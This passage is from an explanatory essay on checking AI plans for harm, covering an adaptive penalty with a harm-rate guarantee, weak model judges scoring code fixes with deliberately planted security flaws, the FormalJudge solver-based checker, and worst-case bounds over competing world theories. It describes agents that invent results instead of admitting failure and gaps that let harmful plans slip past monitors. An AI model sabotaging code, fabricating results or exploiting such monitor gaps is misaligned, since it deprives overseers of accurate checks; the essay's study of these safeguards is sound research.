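where α is the rate of harm that people will tolerate and η controls the size of the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a fully harmful plan raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harm therefore cancels out 19 harmless decisions, and λ can settle only if about one decision in 20 goes wrong. If harm is more frequent, λ keeps rising until the system retreats to the default, which by assumption does no harm.

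This reasoning leads to a guarantee. If λ starts at λ₀ and the system always chooses the default once λ reaches λ̄, then after n decisions

total loss ≤ αn + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1

If λ̄ were 3 and λ started at zero, the last two terms would total 11. People who tolerate a 5% rate would see at most 26 harmful plans in the first 300 and at most 61 in the first 1,000. In practice nobody knows λ̄ beforehand, so people know the excess is limited but not by how much.

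This guarantee holds for any sequence of plans, including one arranged by an adversary, because λ adjusts to whatever happens. Many other statistical guarantees rely on a fixed set of calibration cases and hold only if new cases resemble them. Overman and Bayati tested their method by raising the proportion of sabotaged proposals from 20% to 80% partway through a run. It stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold overshot badly. But λ rises only after harm has occurred, and the guarantee covers only the average over many decisions, so it gives no assurance about the first plan of an unfamiliar kind.

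### How much the weak judges contributed

The main experiment used 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a low-effort, a medium-effort and a high-effort fix. About half of the high-effort fixes contained a security flaw that the researchers had told the model to insert. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after reading it alongside four files chosen at random from the project. The low-effort fix served as the default.

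For comparison, the last column below shows what a developer could expect from ignoring the judges and using the high-effort fix at random, just often enough to deploy the same share of flawed fixes. These figures can be calculated from the published results.

| Tolerated rate of flawed fixes | Flawed fixes deployed | Problems solved | Solved by choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort fix | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
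| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the high-effort fix | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its target or below it, as the theory predicts. The judges, however, added very little. Their advantage over random choice never exceeds 1.2 percentage points in these rows, which is fewer than four problems out of 300. The update rule would keep the rate of harm down with almost any judges, because it can always fall back on the default. What good judges add is useful work at a given level of safety, and these judges could hardly tell flawed fixes from sound ones. (They had a hard job, since the flaws resembled ordinary design choices and each judge saw only a fragment of the project.)

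Caution reduced performance much less in a text adventure with ethical choices. With a tolerated rate of 15%, the agent committed avoidable violations in 12.7% of steps, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and it earned about the same reward in both cases. Always choosing the least harmful option would have cut the reward by about a third. Another language model identified the violations, so the loss reports also depended on a judge.

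### Harms that an average leaves out

Overman and Bayati say that their method doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes. Losses are capped at 1, so a plan that destroys several species of grass scores no higher than any other plan that counts as fully harmful. If one plan in 300 does this, the rate is about 0.3%, and the system still meets a target of 1%.

The reports must also arrive and be accurate. If nobody connects the dying grasses with the fungus, the system records a loss of zero and becomes slightly less cautious. Longer delays weaken the guarantee more, because the bound grows by the largest number of decisions that can be made before a loss is discovered. If people approve 100 plans a year and some harms take ten years to appear, the guarantee allows up to 1,000 more harmful plans.

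The penalty can also favor the wrong plan when every judge overlooks the same effect. Suppose doing nothing has a value of 0. A familiar fungicide is worth 5 to the planner and gets a penalty of 2 because the judges worry about runoff. The engineered fungus is worth 8 and gets a penalty of only 1, because the judges have not thought of the grasses and see little difference between it and doing nothing. If λ is raised for greater caution, the safer fungicide becomes worse than doing nothing once λ passes 2.5, while the dangerous fungus remains acceptable until λ reaches 8.

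A safe default may not exist either. If the wheat disease is about to cause a famine, doing nothing also causes a large loss, and the proof no longer applies. Overman and Bayati tried four defaults in their software test and stayed close to the target with each, but a software project can nearly always wait for a better fix.

### Rules that a program applies

A model judge that considers many requirements at once may overlook one, or accept a planner's excuse for breaking it. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to breaking the user's request into simple questions, answering them from an agent's record, and writing the requirements as formulas in Dafny, a programming language built for proofs. A solver called Z3 then checks whether the answers satisfy the formulas.

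In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if they fly, the hotel booking must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The model extracts five facts from this, namely that there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date. The solver confirms that the cost is within budget but finds that check-in comes before arrival, so the booking fails the check. A model judge that read the whole record might well have missed the one-day mismatch.

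The evidence is strongest for catching agents that invent results instead of admitting failure. With judges of 7 to 72 billion parameters, ordinary ways of using a model as a judge were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents and only 62% to 71% about the largest. FormalJudge stayed between 91% and 96%, even when a model with 7 billion parameters judged an agent ten times its size. On two other benchmarks, one about unsafe actions and one about users' requirements, its accuracy was lower, between 64% and 84%, but still higher than a plain judge's in every comparison.

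These percentages measure agreement with the majority vote of three leading models, which Zhou and colleagues treat as the truth. This choice is awkward because they argue that language models are unreliable judges of one another. One of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison, both for FormalJudge and for the methods it beat.

It is also unclear how much the solver contributes to FormalJudge's results. Zhou and colleagues stress that Dafny gives a proof while a Python script checks only particular cases. But a finished booking is a particular case, and Python can check that 750 is less than 800 just as reliably. FormalJudge did beat a judge that wrote its own Python checks, by about 15 to 22 percentage points on the deception benchmark, but the likelier cause is that it divides the problem into small questions and answers each from the relevant part of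 the record.

The method also rejects some sound plans. A plan must pass every rule to be approved, so each added rule makes a wrongful rejection more likely. If each of 20 rules wrongly fails a sound plan 2% of the time, independently, the judge will refuse 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third, of the sound plans.

FormalJudge is also harder to apply to a plan, because it relies on a record of what an agent did and what happened next. In the Paris example, the arrival date comes from the airline's confirmation. But before a fungus is released, there is no record of where its spores went, so someone has to forecast where they will go.

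### When the rules leave out the harm

The solver's proof covers only the formulas it receives. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes misreads the record and sometimes fails to turn the user's request into the right requirements. The second kind of error appears in their own example, where the user said that the hotel must start on the day of arrival, but the formula requires only that check-in not be before arrival. A hotel booked from 20 March would pass, even though it would leave the traveller without a room for four nights.

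That mistake concerns a requirement the user stated. But a user who wants healthy wheat is unlikely to add that several species of wild grass should survive, and a model that turns the request into rules may not add it either. The solver would then prove that the fungus plan satisfies every rule.

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The world model provides the forecast that FormalJudge lacks. The validators used in formal planning already work this way in small worlds with known rules, but nobody has a comparable model of a countryside. The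 objection about missing rules applies to both the specification and the world model, since the specification may omit the harm, or the world model may omit the route by which spores reach the grasses.

One reply is that people can inspect a written model. Ecologists could search it for missing species before anyone proposed a plan, and a correction would protect every later decision. Nobody can search a language model's judgement this way to see whether it took grasses into account. Being able to inspect the model is a real advantage, but it depends on the ecologists thinking of what is missing.

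People can also write rules that limit how far an action reaches instead of what harm it does. A rule such as "No living spores leave this building" protects the grasses, and it also protects against effects that no biologist has imagined. Verifying it requires a model of filters, doors and clothing, which is much simpler than a model of an ecosystem. However, the rule forbids every outdoor release, even of a fungus that would have cured the wheat and harmed nothing.

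### Planning for the worst theory that might be true

If nobody knows which model of the world is correct, a judge can keep several. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has worked with colleagues on a bound based on this idea. A system assigns a probability to each theory of how the world works, updates these probabilities as evidence arrives, and evaluates a plan by the most alarming theory that is still plausible.

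A theory should count as plausible if its probability is at least δ times its starting value. This threshold comes from a result in probability theory. If one of the theories is true and the system updates correctly by Bayes' rule, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never falls below the threshold. The system can therefore ignore theories below it and use the highest probability of harm among the rest as an upper bound on the true risk. This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

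Suppose there are three theories about the fungus, which started out equally likely:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of serious harm if released |
|---|---|---|
| It survives only on wheat | 90% | 0.1% |
| It also infects close relatives of wheat | 9% | 20% |
| It infects most grasses | 1% | 95% |

The average chance of harm is about 2.8%, which some people might accept. With δ at 5%, the line is 5% of one third, or 1.7%. The third theory falls below that and is excluded, so the bound is 20%. With δ at 1%, the line drops to 0.33%, the third theory counts again, and the bound rises to 95%. People who want more confidence must therefore count less likely theories, and a long enough list will nearly always include one that gives them grounds to reject the plan.

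Evidence can remove a veto. Suppose researchers expose ten distantly related grasses to the fungus and none becomes infected. If this result had a 5% chance under the third theory and was certain under the others, the third theory's probability would fall to about 0.05%, and the stricter bound would drop from 95% to 20%. If a second trial then finds no infection in close relatives of wheat, a result with a 2% chance under either of the dangerous theories, the probabilities of both theories fall below the threshold and the bound drops to 0.1%. In this arrangement, people can also learn from a refusal which experiment might change the answer.

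The calculation assumes that the true theory is on the list. Suppose the fungus survives only on wheat this year but will evolve to infect grasses within ten years, and no theory on the list includes that possibility. Both trials will show no problem, and the bound will fall to 0.1% even though the plan is almost certain to end in disaster. Adding a catch-all theory ("something else happens") doesn't help much, because no one can say what it predicts for the trials or how much harm it implies. If people assume the worst about it, they will have to reject every plan.

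Exact updating is also infeasible for any realistic set of theories about an ecosystem, so a working system would have to approximate it, perhaps with a neural network. The bound would then be only as reliable as the approximation. A planner that searched thousands of plans for one with a low estimated risk would tend to find those whose risk was most underestimated.
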